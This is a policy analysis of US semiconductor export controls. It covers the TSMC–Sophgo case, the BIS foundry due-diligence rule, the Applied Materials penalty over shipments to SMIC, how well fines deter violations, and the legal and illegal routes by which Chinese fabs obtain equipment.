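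The companies deny wrongdoing, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Sophgo says it gave TSMC evidence that it had nothing to do with Huawei, and TSMC says it has delivered nothing to Huawei since September 2020. Huawei denied having put the 910B on the market.

In April 2025, Reuters' sources said TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the American investigation. BIS's largest comparable penalty was the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023, also over sales to Huawei. No penalty against TSMC appears to have followed.

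TSMC obeyed the Commerce Department's order, but the department issued it only after an outside company had bought a processor and taken it apart. The United States had as much leverage over TSMC before the teardown as after it, but for a long time nobody in Washington seems to have known there was anything to stop.

### A presumption that the chip is restricted

BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually called the foundry due-diligence rule. Until then, foundries relied heavily on what customers said their chips could do. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it found that some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded the legal performance limits. Foundries' contracts could prevent them from examining a customer's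 design file, and performance was hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer could also order modest-looking dies and have another company combine them into a powerful processor.

The rule therefore reverses the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a processor or other logic chip with 16- or 14-nanometre or newer technology, BIS presumes that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip. The foundry then needs a licence to export it anywhere the restrictions apply, unless it overcomes the presumption in one of three ways.

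BIS published an initial list of 33 approved chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet. BIS accepts these designers' own statements of their chips' performance because it has already vetted the companies. Companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent can't join the list.

If the foundry packages the chip outside China and other restricted countries, it can certify that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

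BIS approved 24 packaging and testing companies, such as Amkor and ASE, to certify the transistor count of chips they package, under the same limits.

BIS also created a temporary category for designers that it had not yet vetted. A company headquartered in Taiwan or in one of a group of mostly allied countries could qualify if it had no Chinese parent and agreed to provide information through its foundry. The foundry must send BIS a quarterly report with the designer's name and address, its products and the number of chips sold. It also completes a questionnaire about the customer, with questions such as whether the buyer seems to be paying too much or has named a freight company as the final destination. The foundry must investigate any unresolved "yes" before it ships.

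Since April 13, 2026, such a designer has also had to apply for full approval, and its temporary status ends 180 days after it applies. A company that applied on April 13 would have lost that status on October 10 unless BIS had approved it by then.

### One order under the foundry rule

Suppose a designer in Shenzhen orders a driver-assistance chip from TSMC, to be made with 7-nanometre technology. The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the number that the technology can fit into each square millimetre. If the die measures 300 square millimetres and the technology fits 90 million transistors into each, the result is 300 × 90 million, or 27 billion. (The order and the figures are invented.)

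The designer is Chinese, so it can't be a trusted designer. TSMC sends the wafers to ASE in Taiwan, which packages one die in each chip and certifies that each chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This overcomes the presumption that the chips are restricted AI chips, so TSMC can ship the order without the licence those chips require, provided no other control applies, such as an Entity List entry for the designer. The table shows how changes to the order would affect the result in 2026.

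| Change to the order | Transistors in the finished product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 billion | No licence needed under this rule |
| Two dies in each package | 54 billion | Licence needed |
| One larger die of 450 square millimetres | 40.5 billion | Licence needed |
| A packager in China does the work | 27 billion, but no approved company confirms it | Licence needed |
| The designer is Nvidia | Any number | Nvidia's own statement of performance decides |
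| The designer is a South Korean start-up awaiting approval | Any number | Presumption overcome for up to 180 days, with quarterly reports |

The larger die shows why BIS lowered the threshold. With 40.5 billion transistors, it would have fallen below the old warning level of 50 billion. The rule in the row for Chinese packaging closes the gap that worried BIS most, because the foundry would have no reliable way to learn what the customer later did with the dies.

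Sophgo would have had difficulty placing its order under this rule. It is Chinese, so TSMC would have needed a reliable transistor count or a licence, whatever Sophgo said about the chip's performance. A dishonest customer would find this harder to get around than a questionnaire, because a foundry knows which technology it used and how large the die is. BIS also doesn't have to prove that anybody lied. A designer that won't cooperate doesn't get its chips unless the foundry obtains a licence.

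### Is the foundry rule still in force, and has it worked?

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* treats the foundry rule and a worldwide licensing system for AI chips as a pair. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the licensing system, but the foundry rule remained in place. Its application requirements were still in the federal regulations in July 2026, according to the contents list of the eCFR, the government's online edition.

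TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers in November 2026 because of American rules on 16- and 14-nanometre chips (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). Morales describes the controls as new, but like the January 2025 rule, they cover these chip generations and require designers to prove that their chips are allowed. BIS may have tightened the rule, or TSMC may have begun to apply it more strictly.

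The reported pause threatened the supply of chips for phones, televisions and cars. Such ordinary chips should often be able to overcome the presumption, so the delay suggests that the rule also burdens honest customers. It also shows that a cautious foundry, facing a very large fine for a mistake, may refuse orders that BIS would have allowed.

Whether the rule has stopped diversion is much harder to judge. BIS doesn't appear to have published how many quarterly reports it receives, how many designers it has rejected or whether a report has led to an investigation. TSMC could have made the dies that TechInsights found in 2025 before the rule existed, so they aren't evidence that it failed. No other case like Sophgo's has become public, which is mildly encouraging, but similar orders could be going unnoticed, as Sophgo's did until somebody opened a Huawei processor.

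## What happens when suppliers break the rules?

BIS relies on foundries and toolmakers to do much of the checking on buyers, so it has to be able to punish suppliers that break the rules. Its largest case against a toolmaker involved Applied Materials, which sent machines to SMIC through South Korea and agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million.

### Ion implanters for SMIC

An ion implanter fires charged atoms into a wafer to change how the silicon conducts electricity. Applied Materials built the main modules of its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and usually shipped them straight to the customer. SMIC, a major customer, bought 180 machines of various kinds from Applied between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026).

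In spring 2020, Applied's trade-compliance group thought Washington might restrict sales to SMIC and began planning a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would build part of each module, and a subsidiary in South Korea would finish and test the modules, then send them to China. On September 25, BIS notified Applied that it now needed a licence to send SMIC certain goods, including implanters, because of the risk of military use. The next day a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December.

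Applied sought licences, but it worried that SMIC would not wait for them. In January 2021 a manager warned that several competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately. Applied expected that losing the implanter sales would cost it $112–150 million a year, and that losing all of SMIC's business would cost more than $1 billion a year. SMIC was also pressing for delivery, because a shortage of implanters was holding up one subsidiary's expansion.

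The first shipment from Korea went out in March 2021. By June 2022 Applied had sent SMIC equipment for 54 implanters this way, worth about $118.5 million. BIS also charged Applied with two attempted shipments of $3.9 million each, which brought the total to 56 violations worth about $126 million. Applied's compliance software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees overrode the block whenever a shipment passed a checklist the company had written.

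### Why BIS rejected the company's reasoning

The checklist was based on "substantial transformation", an idea from customs law. Applied's compliance group reasoned that if workers in Korea changed the product enough, the finished equipment was foreign-made. It would then fall outside US authority as long as it passed the tests for foreign-made goods, such as the 25% limit on controlled American content. The group relied heavily on the hours of labour in Korea to judge how much the product had changed.

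BIS rejected the first step of this argument because the export regulations don't mention substantial transformation. Applied had started production in Massachusetts to fill an order from SMIC, and had shipped nearly all the remaining parts from there, including the foreign-made ones. BIS therefore treated the equipment as American throughout. The 25% limit applies only to foreign-made products, so Applied should not have used it.

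The decision gives less guidance on toolmakers that really do move production abroad. Each implanter also needed an enclosure and a wafer-handling unit, which came from Asia through Singapore, and BIS accepted that it had no authority over these parts. The law firm ArentFox Schiff finds that the case leaves significant questions about products assembled abroad from American parts. The December 2024 rules on foreign-made equipment have since made it harder to avoid export controls by moving production abroad.

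It is also unclear how far Applied acted in bad faith. BIS repeatedly describes the company's view of the law as a misunderstanding, but another law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), reports that BIS cited evidence of active evasion. The "hyper drive" message fits either reading, since a company that believed it had found a legal route would also have hurried. Intent matters because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. These penalties can reach 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, both closed their investigations of Applied without action.

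### What Applied had to do

Applied Materials' $252 million fine was twice the value of the shipments it was penalized for, the most the law allows. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work for the company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

Applied must also audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China for 2026 and 2027 and send BIS the results. BIS imposed a three-year ban on Applied's exports but suspended it, and can activate the ban if Applied pays late or misses an audit deadline.

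The settlement therefore helps BIS monitor Applied but not SMIC. The audits will check whether Applied follows export law, but they won't cover what SMIC makes with the machines. The order also doesn't require Applied to recover any of the equipment it shipped.

### Other penalties on chip-industry suppliers

Seagate's settlement over sales to Huawei is still the largest BIS penalty, according to Manufacturing Dive. Seagate kept selling to Huawei after its rivals stopped. Cadence, a design-software company, sold products to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, shipped wafers to an affiliate of SMIC. It reported the violation itself and blamed a data-entry error.

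The German company Bosch sent motion sensors and software to Huawei without a license until September 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). Morales (2026) reports in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* that the sales came to $72 million, twice the $36 million fine.

| Supplier | Violations | Penalty date | Sales | Penalty | Penalty as share of sales | How the case came to light |
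|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Nov 2020 – Jul 2022 | Feb 2026 | $126m | $252m | 200% | Not public; first known subpoena in Aug 2022 |
| Seagate | Aug 2020 – Sep 2021 | Apr 2023 | $1.1bn | $300m | 27% | It sold openly, and US Senate staff accused it in 2021 |
| Cadence | 2015 – 2021 | Jul 2025 | About $45m | $140m, including criminal penalties | About 310% | Not public; BIS subpoena in 2021 |
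| GlobalFoundries | Feb 2021 – Oct 2022 | Nov 2024 | $17m | $0.5m | 3% | The company reported itself |
| Bosch | Sep 2020 – Sep 2024 | Jun 2026 | $72m | $36m | 50% | Origin unclear; the company cooperated |

These cases took a long time. Applied's penalty came more than five years after its first violation, Bosch's nearly six and Cadence's about ten. Seagate's took less than three, probably because it had been open about its sales.

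Federal prosecutors sent Applied its first subpoena in August 2022, a month after the last attempted shipment, according to a company filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials receives multiple subpoenas from US government agencies*. But the BIS case number ends in "21". If this is the year BIS opened the case, equipment kept reaching SMIC for months after the investigation began.

BIS also fined several smaller suppliers in 2026 over sales to SMIC, according to a May review by the research firm Kharon (2026). Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, paid $1.5 million over its Chinese subsidiary's dealings. Two American suppliers, Solventum and Coastal PVA Technology, each paid slightly more. Coastal sold brushes that fabs can use in chipmaking. It had no export-compliance procedures, and an executive told BIS that the company hadn't known it needed a licence.

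No inspection of the Chinese buyer appears to have uncovered the violation in any of these cases, or in the case of the dies TSMC made for Sophgo.

### When does a fine deter?

Suppose a supplier makes an illegal sale worth S with a profit margin of m, so it earns m × S. If p is the chance of being caught and the fine is twice the sale, the supplier should expect to pay p × 2S. The fine alone makes the sale unprofitable on average when p × 2S is greater than m × S, or

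p > m/2.

At a margin of 40%, the chance of being caught has to exceed 20%.

Which margin to use is debatable, but the gross margin is probably a better guide to a single illegal sale than the operating margin. The operating margin also subtracts research and administration costs, which Applied has to pay whether or not it makes one more sale. For its 2026 financial year, Applied reported a gross margin of 50.0% and an operating margin of 32.2%, according to Kwon Seo-ah (2026) of iNews24. Using the gross margin puts the threshold at 25% instead of 16%.

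BIS often settles for less than the maximum. If the fine is f times the sale, the threshold becomes m/f.

| Fine as a multiple of the sale | Margin of 30% | Margin of 40% | Margin of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, as for Applied | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| 0.5, as for Bosch | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.27, as for Seagate | Never deters | Never deters | Never deters |

A company with a 30% margin could expect a fine like Seagate's every time it broke the rules and still profit from the sales. Lower fines can reward cooperation, though. Bosch cooperated and became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. If leniency persuades more suppliers to come forward, lower fines will raise the probability that BIS learns of a violation.

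Delay also weakens a fine. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a fine paid five years after the sale costs it about 62% as much as one paid at the time of the sale. At a 40% margin, this raises the threshold from 20% to 32%.

The formula also treats each sale separately, but Applied was trying to keep a customer. If every dollar of illegal sales also protected a dollar of lawful sales at the same margin, the gain would double and the threshold would rise from 20% to 40%.

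A supplier that breaks the rules risks more than a fine. An active export ban would hurt Applied far more than a fine would, because it sells most of its machines abroad. But BIS would hesitate to impose one, as it would with ASML. Criminal charges are a more realistic threat. Cadence, for example, pleaded guilty. Individual managers may also worry more about prison or losing their jobs than about a fine their employer will pay.

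Investors can also punish a company. *Applied Materials under US criminal probe for shipments to China's SMIC* (Freifeld, 2023) reports that Applied's shares fell 7.3% after news of the criminal investigation. At the $110 billion market value that BIS gives for 2022, this would be a loss of about $8 billion, or roughly thirty times the eventual fine. But Applied reported its quarterly results at the same time, so the investigation may explain only part of the fall.

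Penalties don't deter a company that doesn't know it is breaking the law. BIS has responded partly by relying on a broader definition of knowledge. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) explains that the agency's case against Cadence covered what the company had reason to know, including awareness of a "high probability" of a violation. A supplier therefore takes a risk if it ignores warning signs about a buyer.

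David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, wants Congress to raise the maximum fine. It is now twice the value of the sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), he compares this with about $1.2 million per violation for arms exports. The comparison supports his case only for small sales, because twice the price of a $3.9 million implanter is already $7.8 million. Raising the maximum to four times the value of the sale would affect toolmakers more. At a 40% profit margin, it would lower the chance of being fined at which an illegal sale breaks even from 20% to 10%. Pending legislation could raise the fines, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

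### Why toolmakers are reluctant enforcers

A toolmaker that reports a suspicious Chinese fab may lose a valuable customer. China provided 29% of Applied Materials' revenue in the quarter to October 2025, down from a peak of 45% in early fiscal 2024, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Applied Materials Stock Fell Over 4% After-Hours Despite Q4 Beat*. In their annual reports for 2025, ASML, Lam Research and KLA each reported that around a third of sales came from China, though ASML's figure covers only new machines. Tokyo Electron reported about two-fifths for the year to March 2025.

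The companies answer that when they lose a sale in China, a foreign rival often gains it. Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said that foreign competitors can still sell to Chinese customers that his company can no longer serve, according to Reuters, as relayed by TrendForce. The documents in the SMIC case partly support him, because Applied's managers also worried about foreign competitors in internal messages that were not written for legislators. But those messages also show how the fear of losing a customer can lead a supplier to look for a way around the rules.

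Toolmakers also argue that sales to China pay for the research that keeps them ahead. Applied expected wider export restrictions to cost it $600 million in revenue in fiscal 2026, according to Parameter's *Applied Materials (AMAT) Stock Slides on China Demand Warning*. At a 50% gross margin, this is $300 million in lost gross profit, or about 7% of its recent annual research spending.

So far, Applied has not had to cut research. It spent 15% more on research in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 than a year earlier, according to Applied Materials' *Form 8-K* (2026), and its revenue for the full year rose 21% to a record $34.45 billion. Demand for AI chips has more than made up for the lost sales. The argument that lost sales hurt research would be stronger in a downturn, when a toolmaker might have no customers to replace the Chinese ones.

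Even a willing supplier may have trouble finding out who is buying. Exporters used to be able to make Chinese distributors name their final customers. A trade lawyer interviewed by Kharon expects this to become harder, because Beijing has told Chinese businesses to ignore some American sanctions.

### How many people enforce the rules?

BIS's total budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2025, judging by figures in Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Congress raised it to $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The enforcement unit's share rose from $87 million to $122 million.

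Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that the unit had 299 positions in 2026, with 25 officials stationed abroad. These officials enforce controls on many kinds of goods besides chips and chipmaking machines, and also investigate AI-chip smuggling. Kessler called the unit's resources "spread too thin". For fiscal 2027, the administration asked Congress for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad.

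BIS argues that enforcement brings in more money than it costs. Peters counted $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution for fiscal 2025, about three times what the unit cost. Kessler reported that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that administrative penalties had already doubled again by July 2026.

These penalty totals are a poor measure of how well BIS is controlling exports now. Two large settlements can account for most of a year's penalties, and the biggest settlement of 2026 was for shipments that ended in 2022. The totals also leave out violations that BIS prevents.

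More investigators could raise the chance of catching a supplier, but part of Applied's problem was waiting for licences. In 2025 and early 2026, BIS lost many staff, went through a long government shutdown and processed applications more slowly, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). The 2027 budget request would add 370 positions in enforcement but only 38 in the unit that handles licensing, mainly for technical experts to support enforcement cases.

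## How do Chinese chipmakers get around limits on machines and parts?

Most of the foreign machines in China's advanced fabs seem to have arrived legally, although BIS fined Applied Materials for sending SMIC equipment without a licence. US rules can allow an immersion scanner in one Chinese fab and forbid it in another. A company that wants one for advanced chips can therefore often get it by using a buyer or supplier that the rules don't cover, or by buying before they take effect.

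A chipmaker that buys a machine or part the rules allow is using a gap in them, even if officials would have liked to stop the sale. It breaks the rules if it lies about what a machine is for, or moves the machine to a fab that needed a licence to receive it. Inspectors can catch a violation by finding a machine in the wrong place. They can't stop a lawful purchase, though officials may learn from inspections that they need a new rule.

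The public evidence of gaps in the controls is much stronger than the evidence of violations. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department put two Chinese companies, GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, on the Entity List. They had allegedly passed restricted American equipment to SMIC subsidiaries, according to techovedas' *SMIC in the Crosshairs*, an article on a chip-industry website. Few public allegations about machines are this specific, and the department can list a company without proving its case in court.

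| Route | Legal position | Check that would reveal it | Who could make the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying before a rule takes effect | Lawful | Comparing orders with what the fab can install | Toolmakers, or a government that requires notice of exports |
| Buying through a new or unlisted company | Usually lawful if the machine stays there | Finding out who owns, manages and staffs the buyer | Toolmakers' sales staff, or BIS using company registers |
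| Declaring older production while making advanced chips | A violation if a licence rule depends on the declaration | Production records, or taking apart finished chips | Inspectors or toolmakers' engineers in the fab; research firms for the chips |
| Splitting production between linked buildings | Needs a licence if the machine is under US authority | Satellite images of the link, and records of wafers crossing it | Anyone can buy the images; the records are inside the fab |
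| Buying from an allied country | Usually lawful | Comparing sales and licences across countries | US, Dutch and Japanese officials together |
| Buying second-hand | Depends on the machine and its new owner | Matching the serial number to the original sale | The toolmaker, if the new owner asks for service |
| Importing parts for Chinese-made machines | Depends on the part and the buyer | Comparing orders with the machines the buyer has or builds | Parts makers and customs officers |

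### How older machines print finer lines

These routes are worth the trouble because a permitted immersion DUV machine can do part of the work of a forbidden EUV machine. The smallest half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) that a scanner can print in one pass is roughly

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on the fab's process but can't fall below 0.25. For an immersion machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, an aperture of 1.35 and a k of 0.28, the half-pitch is 40 nanometres, so the lines are 80 nanometres apart. The tightest lines on a 7-nanometre-class chip are only about 40 nanometres apart. The fab can print them in two passes:

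1. The scanner prints every second line, and the fab etches these lines into a temporary layer called a hard mask.
2. The fab coats the wafer with fresh resist, and the scanner prints the missing lines, shifted by 40 nanometres.
3. The fab etches the new lines into the same hard mask, then etches the complete pattern into the film underneath.

On a 5-nanometre-class chip, the tightest lines are about 30 nanometres apart, so some layers need three or four patterning passes, each aligned almost exactly. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) therefore restricted several products that help with this work, including machines that deposit carbon hard masks, instruments that measure alignment to within half a nanometre, and software that splits one pattern into several.

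Fabs also use a variant that doubles the lines without a second exposure. They coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two lines of film. A scanner's log would not record this doubling, so an inspector who relied on ASML's data alone could underestimate how advanced a fab's chips were. Logs from the deposition and etching machines would help inspectors detect it.

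### What the extra passes cost

In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) write that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. They estimate that about a dozen layers need two to four passes each on an immersion machine. If a base of 80 steps includes one pass for each of 12 such layers, two passes per layer would bring the total to 92, and four would bring it to 116.

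The next table shows how this could affect cost, using invented prices and yields (the share of chips that work). A wafer holds 80 chips. With a single pass per layer, the wafer costs $10,000 and 80% of its chips work. Each extra pass adds $100 and spoils 1% of the chips that were still good.

| Passes on each of the 12 tightest layers | Extra passes | Cost of the wafer | Good chips | Cost per good chip |
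|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10,000 | 64 | $156 |
| 2 | 12 | $11,200 | 57 | $197 |
| 4 | 36 | $13,600 | 45 | $305 |

The wafer in the last row costs 36% more than the one in the first, but each good chip from it costs almost twice as much. If each extra pass spoiled 2% of the chips instead of 1%, a good chip in the last row would cost about $440.

Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. They cite a technology news item from March 2025 for these estimates, which are hard to reconcile. A fall in yield from 60% to 20% would by itself triple the cost of each working chip, so the 40–50% may refer to the cost per wafer rather than per working chip.

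High costs may not stop SMIC. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, judge that China's advanced logic fabs would lose money without subsidies, but that these subsidies are tiny compared with what China has spent on industries such as steel and solar power.

### Does China have enough scanners?

Fedasiuk and Torres roughly estimate that the immersion machines ASML shipped to China in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre-class wafers. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines that year, and 70% of its immersion sales went to China, which makes about 90 machines. At 275 wafers an hour, a machine that never stopped could expose a wafer 2.4 million times a year.

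That looks somewhat high. Ninety machines could make at most 216 million passes a year. At 92 to 116 passes per wafer, that is enough for 1.9 to 2.3 million wafers, and stops for maintenance and product changes would lower the total. But older dry scanners can print the easier layers, which would free the immersion machines to process more wafers.

Even a much lower figure would be enough for Huawei, which was aiming for 1.6 million processor dies in 2026. If a wafer holds 80 dies and only 20% of them work, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers. So Fedasiuk and Torres are probably right that China already has enough immersion machines for this target.

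Their estimate also suggests that something other than scanners currently limits Huawei's output. The House Select Committee on the CCP collected estimates of Huawei's 2025 production that ranged from 200,000 to 800,000 AI chips, compared with more than 14 million that US companies were expected to make and deploy at home. One of the analyses it cites attributes the limit to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Many of China's scanners also print ordinary chips, and no public figures show how many are used for advanced ones. A threat to withhold new scanners would therefore have little effect on Huawei's production in the short term, though it could limit later growth.

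### What the House committee counted

The committee's October 2025 report has the best public figures on who bought the machines. Over 11 months, its staff collected data from the five largest toolmakers, covering 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. They sorted the Chinese customers by whether they or their known affiliates were on any of three US government lists. The committee called the listed companies "restricted".

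Chinese spending with the five toolmakers rose 66% between 2022 and 2024, while the rules got stricter. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. Five restricted companies, including SMIC and YMTC, were among each toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers.

The figures rely on company data that the committee assumed were accurate, and the companies' financial years don't match. Only one of the three lists, the Entity List, is an export control list. The others concern investment and links to the Chinese military, so a sale to a "restricted" company did not always need a licence.

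The committee also did not look for illegal sales. It said only that it did not accuse any toolmaker of a violation. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* went further and reported that Chinese companies bought the equipment legally.

### Buying before the rules change

China took 26% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024, according to the committee. Chinese orders for one older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, which suggests that China's share didn't rise only because other customers bought less. Chinese orders for two newer models fell to zero over the same period, after the Dutch government restricted them. Buyers had apparently moved to the best machine they could still get. Fedasiuk and Torres blame slow Dutch rule-making, which they say gave Chinese fabs two years to stock up.

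Chinese chipmakers do most of this buying while governments are still negotiating the controls. After BIS issued its December 2024 rule, exporters had until December 31 to comply with most of the equipment controls, and goods already on their way on January 6 had until February 3 to arrive. That was enough time to ship a finished scanner, but not to order and build a new one.

Toolmakers can see stockpiling as it happens because they take the orders and install most of the machines. If a fab buys twenty scanners and asks for help installing eight, the other twelve are probably in storage. The committee wants BIS to require notice of every equipment export, which would give officials some of the same information.

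Buying early doesn't fully protect a fab. Under the December 2024 rule, a software key that renews access to a machine or program needs a licence if that machine or program now needs one, even if the fab bought it before the restriction.

### New companies with old connections

Lam Research's sales show how quickly purchases can move between companies. Companies that were already restricted when they bought provided 29% of its Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7% in 2024. But the share from every company restricted by February 2025 rose from 39% to 59%. So the share from companies that bought shortly before they were restricted rose from about 10% to 52%.

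The committee suspects that these new customers were substitutes for the old ones. That is plausible, but the sales figures can't prove it, because a company equipping its first fab buys a lot of machines whether or not it is acting for another company.

A chipmaker that needs a licence to buy American equipment can share an owner with chipmakers that don't. BIS listed PXW, which the committee describes as part of Huawei's network of fabs, in December 2022. An investment company belonging to the Shenzhen government owned PXW and two other chipmakers, SwaySure and Pengxinxu. BIS did not list those two until December 2024, so for two years American toolmakers could sell them equipment that PXW couldn't buy without a licence. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would make it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

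BIS tried to speed this up in September 2025 with a rule that automatically covers any company at least half owned by a company on the Entity List. The US government suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027.

Even if the rule had been in force, PXW's listing would not have brought SwaySure under it. The rule applies to companies that a listed company owns, and PXW and SwaySure only shared an owner. To cover SwaySure through the rule, BIS would have had to list that owner too.

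A toolmaker may recognise a customer with ties to a listed company before BIS does. BIS tells exporters to be suspicious if a new customer's managers or lead engineers also work for a listed company, or if the customer orders something designed for one. The exporter then has to investigate before it sells. Without such a warning sign, it can generally believe what the customer says, but it must not deliberately avoid learning otherwise.

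### Linked buildings and declared production

SMIC has two fabs joined by a bridge with an automatic track that can carry wafers between them, according to Patel and colleagues. In 2024, one fab made advanced chips and was on the Entity List. The other officially made older chips, so it could import many machines that can be used for both kinds. A wafer could in principle cross the bridge for one production step and then return.

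The bridge shows only that wafers could cross, though Patel and colleagues treat this as an obvious violation. They also identify a chip start-up, Pengjin High-Tech, that was building a fab across the street from PXW, and they describe how a buyer could receive a machine at a warehouse and later move it to any fab. They don't document a machine being moved in either case.

BIS has since closed part of this gap. It now treats physically connected buildings as one facility, so if one makes advanced chips, the restrictions apply to all of them. A fab is exempt only if BIS confirms in writing that the production in question isn't advanced. The rule doesn't cover two separate buildings on the same street, although staff could carry wafers between them in sealed boxes.

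A fab can also change what it declares. The memory maker CXMT had a process that fell under the October 2022 controls. In 2023 BIS changed how it calculated the size of memory features, and the same process then fell just outside the limit. CXMT also renamed the process, from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19. Patel and colleagues suspect that toolmakers lobbied for the new formula, but if it put the process outside the limit, CXMT was complying with the rule.

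A toolmaker can spot some false declarations from the order itself. BIS warns sellers about fabs that say they make older chips but order machines mainly useful for advanced ones. Checking the order doesn't work for the NXT:1980i, because it is a sensible purchase for a 28-nanometre fab but can also make 7-nanometre chips. For machines like that, someone has to check what the fab does after delivery.

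### Buying from allied countries

In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies that were already restricted, and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, according to the House committee. The three American toolmakers together sold them $786 million, 56% less than in 2022. Over the same two years, ASML and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to restricted companies more than tripled.

The committee concludes that allied companies undermined American policy. This conclusion, like the fairness argument for the MATCH Act, is more convincing for Tokyo Electron than for ASML, which has no American rival in scanners. Early figures for 2025 showed a slight fall in both companies' sales to restricted buyers, but the committee couldn't tell whether the fall would last.

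American companies also used foreign factories. Patel and colleagues report that Lam could not export an etching chamber from the United States to an advanced Chinese fab, but could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia if no Americans took part. The December 2024 rule closed much of this gap because Malaysia is not exempt.

No single government can easily see this pattern. US officials know which licences American companies have requested, but a Dutch sale may need no American licence. The House committee could compare the companies only because all five cooperated.

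### Second-hand machines and imported parts

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an advanced Chinese fab getting a restricted machine second-hand, but BIS still considers it a risk. It warns suppliers about distributors that order chipmaking equipment but have no factory, about machines with an unclear licence history, and about machines altered for more advanced production.

The check often happens when the new owner asks for service. The toolmaker can compare the serial number with its sales records, and under the BIS guidance it must resolve any doubt before repairing or upgrading the machine. An owner can avoid the check by using unofficial repairers.

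Imported parts are harder to track. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, so Chinese toolmakers trying to replace ASML or Lam may need foreign parts. The House committee wants BIS to ask the industry which components matter most and restrict those, but it doesn't document a case of illegal import. Fedasiuk and Torres see a real risk that a Chinese company could buy the parts of a scanner in several countries and assemble them at home, but they say this would be much slower and more difficult than buying a whole machine.

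A part may look like an ordinary spare for a foreign machine that a fab already owns. BIS tells exporters of certain controlled military and space parts to be suspicious of an order big enough for a hundred machines if the country has only two. Makers of chip-equipment parts could apply the same test if toolmakers told them how many machines each fab had.

### Which kind of rule is hardest to avoid?

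Governments can restrict a sale based on the buyer's name, what the buyer says it will make, what the machine can do, or the country it is going to.

| Basis of the rule | What officials have to know | How a buyer can avoid it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named buyer | Who is behind each company | Use a company that isn't listed | Constant investigation, with new companies always a step ahead |
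| Declared use | What happens inside the fab | Give a false declaration, or change production later | Inspections that need the fab's and usually Beijing's consent |
| Machine's capability | What the machine can do, including after upgrades | Buy a model just below the limit and improve it | Makers of older chips lose useful machines |
| Whole country | Whether the machine has entered the country | Buy early, smuggle, or import parts | The largest loss of sales, and disputes with allies |

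Restricting sales to named buyers does the least harm to other customers, and the fall in American sales to restricted companies suggests it can work when enforced. But listing a company doesn't always stop its supply. Two toolmakers told the House committee of 262 applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved exports were very likely for non-advanced production, which BIS's policy allowed.

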